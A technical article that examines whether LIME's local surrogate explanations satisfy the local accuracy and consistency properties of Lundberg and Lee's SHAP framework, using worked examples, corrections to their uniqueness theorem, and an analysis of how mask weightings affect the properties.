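# Whether LIME-style local explanations satisfy local accuracy and consistency

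## How a local surrogate explains a prediction, and the properties it is tested against

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model without looking inside the model. It switches off parts of the input, such as words in an email or patches of a photograph, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model whose coefficients are the explanation. Keeping a word with a large positive coefficient tends to raise the output, and keeping one with a large negative coefficient tends to lower it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, counts more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

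Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data set.

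Investigating a model with LIME depends on coefficients that describe the model correctly. LIME's creators chose its settings by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that with those settings the coefficients violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Roughly, local accuracy means that the coefficients add up to the output they explain, and consistency means that a feature's coefficient does not fall when the model changes to respond more strongly to that feature. The exact definitions refer to quantities that LIME computes, so this section describes the procedure first.

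### The procedure

LIME starts by dividing the input into $M$ interpretable features, each either on or off. The model need not use these features. For example, a text classifier may run on word embeddings while its explanation is in terms of words. The division limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no selection of image patches can explain because the tone is in all of them.

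Next, LIME randomly samples masks, which are strings of $M$ ones and zeros that record which features to keep. The all-ones mask represents the input itself. LIME samples masks rather than using all of them because twenty features already allow more than a million.

For each mask, LIME builds an altered input that keeps the features in a set $S$ and replaces every other feature with a stand-in value. It then runs the model on this input to get the masked output, $v(S)$. If $N$ is the set of all features, $v(N)$ is the output being explained and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with every feature absent. For a classifier, $v(S)$ is the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation. The running time depends on the number of masks and how long the model takes to run on each input. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 masks in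 under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining each prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

Masks that keep most of the input count for more. Their weight comes from a kernel,

$$\pi(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D(z)$ is the distance between mask $z$ and the all-ones mask and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With a small width, only masks close to the full input influence the fit. With a very large one, all masks count nearly alike. The source code of LIME takes the square root of this expression, which turns $\sigma^2$ into $2\sigma^2$. Anyone who carries a width over from the paper's formula to the software therefore has to divide it by $\sqrt{2}$ to get the same weights.

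The surrogate is a linear model on masks, $g(z)=\varphi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_i z_i$, with an intercept $\varphi_0$ and one coefficient per feature. LIME chooses it to minimise a weighted squared loss plus a penalty on complexity:

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(v(S_z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $S_z$ is the set of features that mask $z$ keeps, and the sum runs over the sampled masks. In the original paper, $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate has at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, which makes $K$ a hard limit. Solving that problem directly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

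The released software works differently by default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. If the user asks for more, it fits all features together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit uses scikit-learn's *Ridge*, a regression that adds a penalty to the loss, which in LIME is 1 times the sum of squared coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, consider this penalty negligible in ordinary use, since the loss grows with the number of masks (5,000) and the penalty only with the number of distinct words (a few dozen).

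What the user finally sees is a list of features with their coefficients $\varphi_i$, sorted by size. These coefficients are the attributions.

### What "absent" means in text, images and tables

The fit depends on $v(S)$, which in turn depends on what replaces a missing feature. For text, LIME by default deletes every occurrence of a missing word. If the model depends on word order, the user can instead treat each word position as a separate feature, and LIME then replaces the missing word with the string "UNKWORDZ".

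In the image version of LIME, the features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Descriptions differ on what replaces an absent superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues gray it out, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling it with an average of neighbouring pixels. LIME's source code fills each absent superpixel with its own mean colour unless the user picks another, although a comment in the same file gives the default as the mean colour of the image. The fill colour affects the superpixel's coefficient. Filling a patch of even blue sky with its own mean colour hardly alters the image, so the output barely changes and the coefficient is small. Filling the same patch with gray could change the output a good deal.

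A table has no obvious way to leave a value out. By default, LIME splits each numerical column at its quartiles and uses the range containing the input's value as the interpretable feature, for instance "age between 28 and 37". The feature is absent when the value comes from one of the other three ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the software picks a range at random for each column and draws a new value from it, so even a kept feature gets a new value from its own range. Two rows with the same mask can therefore produce different outputs, and $v(S)$ is best read as the average output over such rows. $v(N)$ could then be either the model's output on the exact row, which is what local accuracy concerns, or its average output over rows in the same ranges.

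Knab and colleagues describe further options, such as a fixed reference value for a table column. The defaults below come from LIME's documentation and source code, and from the two analyses by Garreau and his co-authors.

| | Text | Images | Tables (numerical columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | distinct word | superpixel | quartile range of a column |
| Absent | all occurrences deleted | own mean colour | value from another range |
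| Drawing of masks | number of deletions uniform, then a random set of that size | fair coin for each superpixel | each feature kept with probability 1/4 |
| Distance to the full input | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Weight of the empty mask (full input = 1) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |
| Number of masks | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
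| Maximum number of features reported | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) | 10 |

The widths for text and images are equivalent, because the text code multiplies the distance by 100. Mardaoui and Garreau show that a text mask's weight depends only on the share of words it removes. Their formula gives a weight of about 0.50 to a mask that removes half the words. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75 × number of columns). With ten columns, this is 2.74, while the formula in the documentation gives 2.37.

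Local accuracy depends on two masks, the full one and the empty one, and neither has much influence in most default fits. The full input is one of the 1,000 or 5,000 rows, and random draws rarely repeat it. For a document of 20 distinct words, about one sampled mask in 20 is empty, and its weight is 0.0003. For an image of 20 superpixels, a random mask is empty about once in a million draws, so LIME will almost certainly not run the model on it. The empty mask has more influence for tables. With ten numerical columns, about 6% of the masks are empty, and each has a weight of 0.41.

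### The properties, on an example with two symptoms

Lundberg and Lee call a method an additive feature attribution method if its surrogate has the linear form given above, an intercept plus one term per feature. They place six existing methods, including LIME, in this class and state the properties for the whole class.

One of their own test cases is small enough to work through by hand. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. Lundberg and Lee used it in a user study, where they asked people to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. The input to explain is the patient with both, and "absent" just means that the patient lacks the symptom:

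$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{\text{fever}\})=5,\quad v(\{\text{cough}\})=5,\quad v(\{\text{fever},\text{cough}\})=2.$$

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in masked output when it is added to a given set of kept features. Fever adds 5 to the score of a patient with no other symptoms but subtracts 3 if the patient already has a cough. No single coefficient can reproduce both numbers, so every additive explanation of this model is a compromise, and the properties limit which compromises are acceptable.

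Local accuracy consists of two equations:

$$\varphi_0=v(\varnothing)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_i=v(N).$$

The surrogate must agree with the model when everything is absent and at the input itself. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the attributions must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference in the model's output between the two cases. For the sickness score, this difference is 2.

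The property that Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy" requires only that the surrogate equal the model's output at the input. The condition that the intercept equal $v(\varnothing)$ appears later in their paper, with the theorem on the kernel that recovers Shapley values, where infinite weights on the empty and full masks force both equations to hold. Without that condition, any attributions satisfy local accuracy if the intercept is set to $v(N)-\sum\varphi_i$, and the intercept is not in the list of attributions that the user reads. For example, the sickness score at the input is 2. An explanation that gives fever 10 and cough −4 matches it with an intercept of −4, because 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and attributions of zero for both symptoms match it with an intercept of 2. If the intercept must equal $v(\varnothing)=0$, both explanations fail, because the first gives 6 at the input and the second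 gives 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues write LIME's surrogate without an intercept, so its value is zero when all features are absent. This matches the model only if $v(\varnothing)$ is zero, as it is for the sickness score. The LIME software fits the intercept freely, so its surrogate need not equal $v(\varnothing)$ when all features are absent, nor must it equal $v(N)$ when all are present.

The local prediction gap is the surrogate's value at the input minus the model's output. An example from a blog post in the LIME repository shows why the gap matters to someone reading an explanation. A classifier gives a text a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. According to the post, removing both words would lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This calculation subtracts the surrogate's coefficients from the model's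 output. If the surrogate's value for the full text were 0.50, its estimate for the shortened text would be 0.24, and the reader could not tell this from the weights alone. The software returns the surrogate's value at the input and, in verbose mode, prints it next to the model's output. A gap of zero establishes only half of local accuracy, because it does not test the intercept.

Missingness is a minor condition by comparison. It requires $\varphi_i=0$ for any feature missing from the input being explained, such as a dictionary word that the document does not contain. Lundberg and Lee note that all the methods they discuss satisfy it, and LIME's text version gives weights only to words in the document. Missingness is easy to confuse with the requirement that a null feature get zero, but a null feature is present in the input and all its marginal contributions are zero.

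Consistency compares two models on the same features, with masked outputs $v$ and $v'$. If

$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\ \ge\ v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\quad\text{for every set } S \text{ without } i,$$

then $\varphi_i(v')\ge\varphi_i(v)$. In words, if none of a feature's marginal contributions falls, its attribution must not fall. Suppose someone revises the sickness score so that a patient with both symptoms gets 5 instead of 2. Fever's marginal contributions were 5 and −3 and are now 5 and 0. A consistent method may leave fever's attribution where it was or raise it, but may not lower it.

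### The Shapley values of the sickness score

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's marginal contributions over all orders in which the features could join:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $M!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the empty set and the pair of other features each get a weight of 1/3, and each single other feature gets 1/6. Lundberg and Lee's formula for Shapley regression values matches the one here and is the better one to implement. Their Theorem 1 sums over masks that already contain the feature but keeps the weights for sets without it, which produces the undefined term (−1)! at the full mask.

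Two features can join in two orders. If fever joins first, it contributes 5 − 0 = 5, and if it joins after cough, it contributes 2 − 5 = −3. Its Shapley value is the average, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Cough has the same two contributions, so its Shapley value is also 1, and the two values sum to 2, as local accuracy requires. Shapley values always sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The contributions in any single order add up to this total because each step starts from the output where the previous one ended, and averaging over orders preserves it.

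Shapley values are also consistent. Each is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights, so it cannot fall if none of those contributions falls. In the revised model, where both symptoms together score 5, fever's value rises from 1 to (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Lundberg and Lee base their case against LIME on a theorem that no other additive method has all the properties, but rules that satisfy only local accuracy or only consistency are easy to find.

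One such rule gives each feature the drop in output when it alone is removed from the full input, so fever and cough get −3 each. The rule is consistent because it gives each feature one of that feature's marginal contributions, unaltered. It is not locally accurate because, with the intercept at 0, the surrogate's value at the input is −6, while the model's output is 2.

Another rule divides $v(N)$ in proportion to what each feature scores alone, which makes it locally accurate whenever $v(\varnothing)=0$. However, it violates consistency. Consider a variant of the sickness score in which cough alone scores 9 and both symptoms together score 6. Fever's marginal contributions are 5 and −3 in both models, but its attribution falls from 6 × 5/14, or about 2.14, in the variant to 2 × 5/10 = 1 in the original. Its Shapley value is 1 in both. Looking at the original score alone would not reveal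 the violation, because the proportional rule gives both symptoms 1 there, the same as their Shapley values.

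## What the uniqueness theorem proves about LIME

The rule that removes one feature at a time is consistent but not locally accurate, and the reverse is true of the proportional rule. In Theorem 1, Lundberg and Lee claim more generally that only one additive feature attribution method, the one that returns Shapley values, has local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Since all the methods they discuss satisfy missingness, they infer that those that don't return Shapley values, including LIME, violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

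The theorem as printed is false because it omits a symmetry condition and does not fix the intercept. Both gaps are easy to repair, and the inference about LIME mostly holds, but it shows only that LIME fails one of the properties on at least one model.

### Young's theorem

Lundberg and Lee derive Theorem 1 from a result in cooperative game theory that Peyton Young published in 1985. A cooperative game assigns a payoff $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players, with $v(\varnothing)=0$, and an allocation rule divides $v(N)$ among them. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with these properties:

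- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal shares. Players $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither.
- Strong monotonicity: if none of a player's marginal contributions falls from one game to another, neither does the player's share. This is consistency, stated for players.

Strong monotonicity implies that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same share in both, because the condition applies in both directions. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, uses this to extend the argument from games to models. A model's masked outputs are not quite a game, because the output with every feature absent is usually not zero. Subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from all of them changes no marginal contribution, so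 a consistent method must give the same attributions before and after.

The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simple parts. For a group $T$, let $u_T(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of such terms with suitable coefficients. The sickness score, for example, is

$$v=5\,u_{\{\text{fever}\}}+5\,u_{\{\text{cough}\}}-8\,u_{\{\text{fever},\text{cough}\}}.$$

The proof is by induction on the number of terms. With no terms, every payoff is zero and all players are interchangeable, so everyone gets zero. For a longer game, suppose the properties determine the shares in every shorter one. If a player is missing from some term's group, deleting that term doesn't change the player's marginal contributions, so the player's share is the same as in the shorter game. The remaining players belong to every term's group, so they are interchangeable and split what is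 left equally. Efficiency determines how much is left.

To find fever's share of the sickness score, we delete the cough term, which leaves $5\,u_{\{\text{fever}\}}-8\,u_{\{\text{fever},\text{cough}\}}$, a game with a total of −3. The fever term doesn't involve cough, so cough's share of this game is the same as its share of the −8 term alone, which is −4 by symmetry. Fever gets the rest, −3 − (−4) = 1, which is its Shapley value. We needed symmetry only to halve the −8, the part of the score that belongs to the two symptoms jointly.

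### Consistency does not imply symmetry

Lundberg and Lee knew that Young's theorem includes symmetry. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper, they listed symmetry as an assumption alongside efficiency and monotonicity. They dropped it from the 2017 paper as redundant, citing a proof in the supplement.

The sickness score shows that it is not redundant. Suppose a method always adds fever first and cough second, whatever the model, and credits each symptom with the change it causes. Fever gets 5 − 0 = 5 and cough gets 2 − 5 = −3, so the method assigns the whole −8 in the decomposition above to cough.

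This rule has every property in Theorem 1. The attributions sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, as the contributions in any single order do. The rule is consistent because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, computed from the same sets in every model. Missingness adds no constraint here because the patient has both symptoms. Yet the attributions differ from the Shapley values, which are 1 and 1. Van Batenburg proves the same for any number of features. In his example, a two-feature model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both. His rule gives the features 2 and 1, although they are interchangeable.

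Fisher shows in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an undated comment on the 2017 paper, that any weighted average over orders is locally accurate and consistent if the weights are non-negative, sum to one and stay the same for every model. A single order is the case where one order gets all the weight, and the Shapley value is the case where all orders get equal weight.

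Giving some feature orders more weight than others can be sensible. Fisher imagines an analyst who estimates the risk that a health worker has COVID-19 from a cough check, a fever check and a nasal swab. The estimate is 0.10 before any results and 0.98 after all three. Learning of the fever first raises it by 0.10, but learning of it right after a positive swab raises it by only 0.03. Fever's Shapley value, which weights all orders equally, is about 0.07. If swabs always come last in practice, and only the two orders that end with the swab count, fever gets 0.10. Someone explaining a model without such background knowledge has no reason to favour one feature over another, so symmetry is a fair requirement for them, though still an extra one.

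Fisher and van Batenburg trace the error to the same place, around Equation 9 of the supplementary proof, where Lundberg and Lee swap two features $i$ and $j$. The swap is valid only if renaming the features renames their attributions and changes nothing else. Game theorists call this property anonymity, and Fisher notes that it is stronger than symmetry, so the proof assumes more than it is meant to derive. Consistency cannot justify the swap because it compares one feature's attribution across two models and does not cover how two features compare within one model.

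Weighted averages over orders are not the only rules that satisfy the printed theorem, a question Fisher leaves open. Another rule adds 10 to fever's Shapley value and subtracts 10 from cough's in every model. It is locally accurate because the total is unchanged, and consistent because every comparison between two models is unchanged. For the sickness score, it gives fever 11 and cough −9. No weighted average over orders can give fever 11, because fever's marginal contributions are 5 and −3.

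That rule gives fever 10 even in a model that ignores fever. Missingness as printed does not exclude this, since it concerns only features missing from the input. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, restate missingness to require that null features get zero. They call the two forms equivalent, but only theirs would exclude the rule. Their version still cannot replace symmetry, because the fever-first rule also gives null features zero. Michiels and colleagues repeat the claim that three properties suffice, but say in a footnote that other researchers think more are needed.

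If the intercept is also fixed at $v(\varnothing)$, adding symmetry restores uniqueness. But Van Batenburg points out that symmetry must apply only to features present in the input, or it conflicts with missingness. If two features are interchangeable but the input has only one of them, missingness gives the absent feature zero attribution. Symmetry then gives the present one zero too, and the attributions cannot account for the output. In LIME, every interpretable feature comes from the input being explained, so this conflict does not arise.

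The formula in Theorem 1 also needs correcting. Fisher cites an errata document in which Lundberg and Lee acknowledge a typo in the formula. Even where the printed formula is defined, it can violate local accuracy. Van Batenburg gives an example with three features, two of which are present in the input. The model outputs 0 with no features, 2 with exactly those two, and 1 otherwise. The printed formula assigns 1/2 to each of the two present features, so the attributions add up to 1 although the model's output is 2.

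### Why the intercept must be anchored

Adding symmetry alone does not make the theorem hold, because local accuracy as printed does not fix the intercept. A method that assigns zero to every feature in every model can therefore satisfy local accuracy by setting the intercept to the model's output, and it is also symmetric and consistent.

A less trivial example is a model with three features that outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Consider the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions evenly over all sets of the other features. Each feature has four such sets, and adding the feature changes the output only for the set with both of the others. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4. With an intercept of 1/4, the surrogate's value at the input is

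$$\tfrac14+3\cdot\tfrac14=1,$$

exactly the model's output. The Banzhaf value is consistent for every model, because it is an average of marginal contributions with fixed positive weights, and it is symmetric because those weights are the same for every feature.

Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, because a feature changes the output only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. So two different rules satisfy missingness, consistency, symmetry and local accuracy as printed. The example needs three features because the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same with two.

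Requiring the intercept to equal $v(\varnothing)$ distinguishes the Shapley surrogate from the Banzhaf surrogate. Here $v(\varnothing)=0$, so the Banzhaf surrogate has a value of only 3/4 at the input, while the Shapley surrogate has a value of 1. Van Batenburg and Fisher both include this requirement in their definitions of local accuracy. If the intercept is fixed this way and symmetry is also required, Young's theorem applies and the Shapley values are the only solution.

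### What follows for LIME

Because the theorem requires symmetry, a method that does not return Shapley values might fail only that property, as the fever-first rule does. This possibility matters little for LIME. Suppose the fit uses all masks, keeps all features, and weights each mask only by how many features it removes, as LIME's default text and image kernels do. Swapping two interchangeable features then leaves the loss unchanged, so if the loss has a single minimum, the two features must get equal coefficients.

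So this idealised LIME is symmetric, and Lundberg and Lee's conclusion holds for it. If its attributions differ from the Shapley values on any model, it violates local accuracy or consistency. In an actual run, randomly drawn masks can give interchangeable words slightly different coefficients, and a cap on the number of reported features can leave one of them out.

The theorem does not determine which property a non-Shapley rule fails. For example, the rule that removes one feature at a time and the proportional rule fail different properties. This difference matters to someone who needs attributions that add up to the output, and to someone who wants to compare two versions of a model.

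The theorem also does not measure how far a rule misses local accuracy, so it does not distinguish small errors from large ones. A rule that is 99% Shapley value and 1% Banzhaf value is consistent and symmetric, and with an anchored intercept its surrogate gives 0.9975 instead of 1 for the model with three features. Removing one feature at a time also fails local accuracy, but it gives −6 instead of 2 for the sickness score.

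Evidence on the size of LIME's violations has to come from experiments. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee ran the open-source LIME on two decision trees and compared its estimates with Shapley values. For a tree that used only 3 of 100 features, the magnitudes differed noticeably. For a tree that used all 10 of its features, some effects had the opposite sign. These differences are large, but the experiments don't show how much of them comes from violating local accuracy and how much from violating consistency.

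The theorem also does not show that any particular LIME explanation is wrong. It is about rules applied to all models, and a rule that fails on one model can be correct on another. Suppose fever adds 3 points to a score and cough adds 2, whether or not the patient has the other symptom. The four masked outputs are 0, 3, 2 and 5, and a surrogate with intercept 0 and coefficients 3 and 2 fits them exactly. LIME without a penalty finds this surrogate under any kernel with positive weights, as long as its sample contains enough different masks. Its attributions are then the Shapley values. Under these conditions, LIME's attributions can differ from the Shapley values only when features interact, because otherwise a linear surrogate fits every masked output exactly.

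Finally, the theorem takes the masked outputs as given. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the definition of $v$ is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two people who fill an absent image patch with different colours can both compute exact Shapley values and still get different attributions for the patch, and Theorem 1 gives no basis for choosing between the colours.

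### The same argument applied to tree ensembles

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) soon made the same case against attribution methods for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) developed the argument. Their main target among methods for explaining single predictions was one by Ando Saabas, which follows the input down a tree and credits the change in average output at each split to the feature tested there.

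Lundberg and colleagues compare two small trees. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. The four combinations of fever and cough are equally common. When a feature is absent, the output is the average over patients who match on the remaining features. Model A splits on fever first, while Model B splits on cough first because cough matters more in that model. The attributions for a patient with both symptoms are as follows.

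| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Output for this patient | 80 | 90 |
| Saabas: fever, cough | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley: fever, cough | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

Cough's marginal contributions are 20 and 40 in Model A and 25 and 45 in Model B. Both contributions rise by 5, and so does cough's Shapley value, but its Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25. This fall makes the Saabas method inconsistent, although it is locally accurate because its attributions sum to the right total in both models. The same trees show that two common measures of a feature's importance across a whole data set are also inconsistent. The number of splits that use the feature and the reduction in error from those splits both rank cough below fever in Model B.

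Cough's attribution falls because the order of features changes with the tree. If the order were the same in both trees, the attribution would rise, from 40 to 45 with fever first or from 20 to 25 with cough first. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the method's use of a single order, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the fever-first rule also uses a single order and is consistent.

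Uniqueness alone would not prove the Saabas method inconsistent either. In Model A, the method gives two interchangeable symptoms 20 and 40, so it fails symmetry, which would be enough to explain why it does not return Shapley values. The pair of trees proves the inconsistency, because cough's contributions go up from one tree to the other while its attribution goes down. The main text of the 2017 paper on LIME has no such pair of models for LIME.

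## Choosing how masks are weighted: which kernels keep which property

Whether such a pair of models exists for LIME depends on how the fit weights the masks. Some weightings guarantee consistency for every model, some guarantee local accuracy, and many guarantee neither. The Shapley kernel, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in place of LIME's own weighting, guarantees both.

To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose the fit has no penalty and keeps all features, and LIME draws enough masks to make sampling noise negligible. The attributions then depend on the masked outputs and on each mask's total weight $w(S)$, which is the probability of drawing the mask times its kernel weight, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. Drawing a mask twice as often has the same effect as doubling its kernel weight, so the kernel alone does not determine which properties hold. Sarpong and Commey sort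 attribution methods by the choices behind them, and they likewise classify LIME by its distribution of altered inputs, which determines what counts as local.

### Weights that factor

At the minimum of the squared loss, the surrogate's weighted errors sum to zero over all masks, because otherwise changing the intercept would improve the fit. They also sum to zero over the masks that keep feature $i$, because otherwise changing $\varphi_i$ would improve it. The weighted errors over the remaining masks, which drop $i$, must therefore sum to zero too. So the surrogate and the model have the same weighted mean over the masks that keep $i$, and also over the masks that drop it.

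Let $\bar v_i^{+}$ and $\bar v_i^{-}$ be the model's weighted mean outputs over those two groups of masks. Let $d_{ij}$ be the share of masks, by weight, that keep feature $j$ in the group with $i$, minus the share that keep $j$ in the group without $i$. Equating the means and subtracting gives

$$\bar v_i^{+}-\bar v_i^{-}=\varphi_i+\sum_{j\neq i}d_{ij}\,\varphi_j .$$

The left side is the mean output with feature $i$ on minus the mean output with it off, which is the simplest measure of what the feature does. The sum on the right corrects for other features that are more or less common when $i$ is on.

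The correction is zero if $w(S)$ factors into one term per feature, with each term depending only on whether that feature is on or off. Drawing masks in proportion to such weights turns each feature $j$ on independently with some probability $q_j$, so every $d_{ij}$ is zero and $\varphi_i=\bar v_i^{+}-\bar v_i^{-}$.

The other features also follow the same distribution in both groups, so each mask with $i$ can be paired with the mask that differs from it only in $i$:

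$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}P_i(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad P_i(S)=\prod_{j\in S}q_j\prod_{j\notin S,\;j\neq i}(1-q_j).$$

Each attribution is therefore an average of the feature's marginal contributions, with positive weights that do not depend on the model. This is also why the Shapley value is consistent, so every weighting that factors gives consistent attributions.

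If all masks have equal weight, every coin is fair, so all sets of other features count equally and the attributions are the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman proved this in game theory, as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) recounts. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied the result to LIME and added two extreme kernels. One gives weight only to the full mask and the masks that lack a single feature, and it returns the drop in output when each feature alone is removed. The other gives weight only to the empty mask and the masks with a single feature, and it returns the rise in output when each feature alone is added to the empty mask. Both are limits of the formula above, the first as the coins' probability of coming up "on" approaches 1 and the second as it approaches 0.

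For the sickness score, whose outputs are 0 with neither symptom and 2 with both, the three weightings give the following surrogates:

| Weighting | Fever, cough | Intercept (model: 0) | Value at the input (model: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask and masks lacking one feature | −3, −3 | 8 | 2 |
| All masks equally | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty mask and masks with one feature | 5, 5 | 0 | 10 |

All three weightings are consistent. The two extreme weightings each satisfy one half of local accuracy and miss the other by 8. Even weights give the same attributions as the Shapley values here, but the surrogate is 2 too high at both ends.

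A weighting that factors across features cannot satisfy both halves of local accuracy for every model if it gives every mask some weight. Consider the model $z_1z_2$, which outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is on under the weighting. Turning on feature 1 adds 1 to the output when feature 2 is on and 0 when it is off, so $\varphi_1=q_2$, and likewise $\varphi_2=q_1$. The intercept is then $-q_1q_2$ instead of 0, and the surrogate's value at the input is $1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$ instead of 1. Both errors are zero only if one feature is never on and the other always is, which would give some masks zero weight.

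Even weights give up local accuracy, but the resulting Banzhaf value has a property that Covert and colleagues call 2-efficiency, which means that if two features merge into one that switches them together, the merged feature gets the sum of their values. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only when all three of its features are present, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. If the features are superpixels and a coarser segmentation joins two of them, the joint superpixel has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, the sum of the two original values. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, less than the original sum of 2/3. This may be a reason to prefer even weights when it is unclear how finely to divide an image. Covert and colleagues regard the Shapley value as the most complete summary overall, but they concede that the choice between the two forms of efficiency may depend on the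 use.

### Why a consistent fit gives null features zero

Showing that a weighting is inconsistent normally involves finding two models, as Lundberg and colleagues did for decision trees. For least squares without a penalty, a single model is enough because the fit is linear. The attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions, and multiplying a model's outputs by a number multiplies its attributions by the same number. Garreau and von Luxburg derive this linearity from their formulas for LIME's coefficients, and Mardaoui and Garreau do the same from theirs.

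A linear method gives every feature an attribution of zero in the model that always outputs 0. A null feature in any model has marginal contributions of zero, as it does in the constant model, so a linear method that is also consistent must give it zero in both models. A linear method that gives a null feature a nonzero attribution is therefore inconsistent.

The test also yields an explicit pair of models that violates consistency. Suppose a null feature $i$ gets attribution $c\neq0$ in some model $u$. Adding $0.1z_i$ and a multiple of $u$ to any model raises every marginal contribution of $i$ by 0.1, because $i$ contributes nothing in $u$. Its attribution changes by 0.1 plus the same multiple of $c$, so it falls if the multiple has the right sign and is large enough.

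Giving null features zero attribution is necessary for consistency but not quite sufficient. If a linear method does this, it gives feature $i$ the same attribution in any two models where $i$ has the same contributions, because $i$ is null in the difference between the models. The attribution is then a fixed weighted sum of the feature's contributions, and the method is consistent exactly when none of the weights is negative. In an unpenalised fit, the weights also sum to 1, because the fit reproduces the model $z_i$ exactly. When the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, game theorists call the attribution a probabilistic value.

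### One model under four weightings

The model $z_1z_2$, with a third feature that it ignores, is small enough to fit by hand and shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. Its output is 1 for the masks $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ and 0 for the other six.

| Weighting | Attributions | Intercept | Value at the input | Locally accurate | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 masks equally | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1/4 | 3/4 | no | yes |
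| The 7 non-empty masks equally | 5/8, 5/8, 1/8 | −1/2 | 7/8 | no | no |
| Both anchors imposed, two-feature masks count double | 5/9, 5/9, −1/9 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Shapley kernel | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

"Both anchors imposed" means that the fit must match the model exactly on the empty and full masks. The Shapley kernel also requires this. With three features, that kernel gives the other six masks equal weight, according to the formula in *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021).

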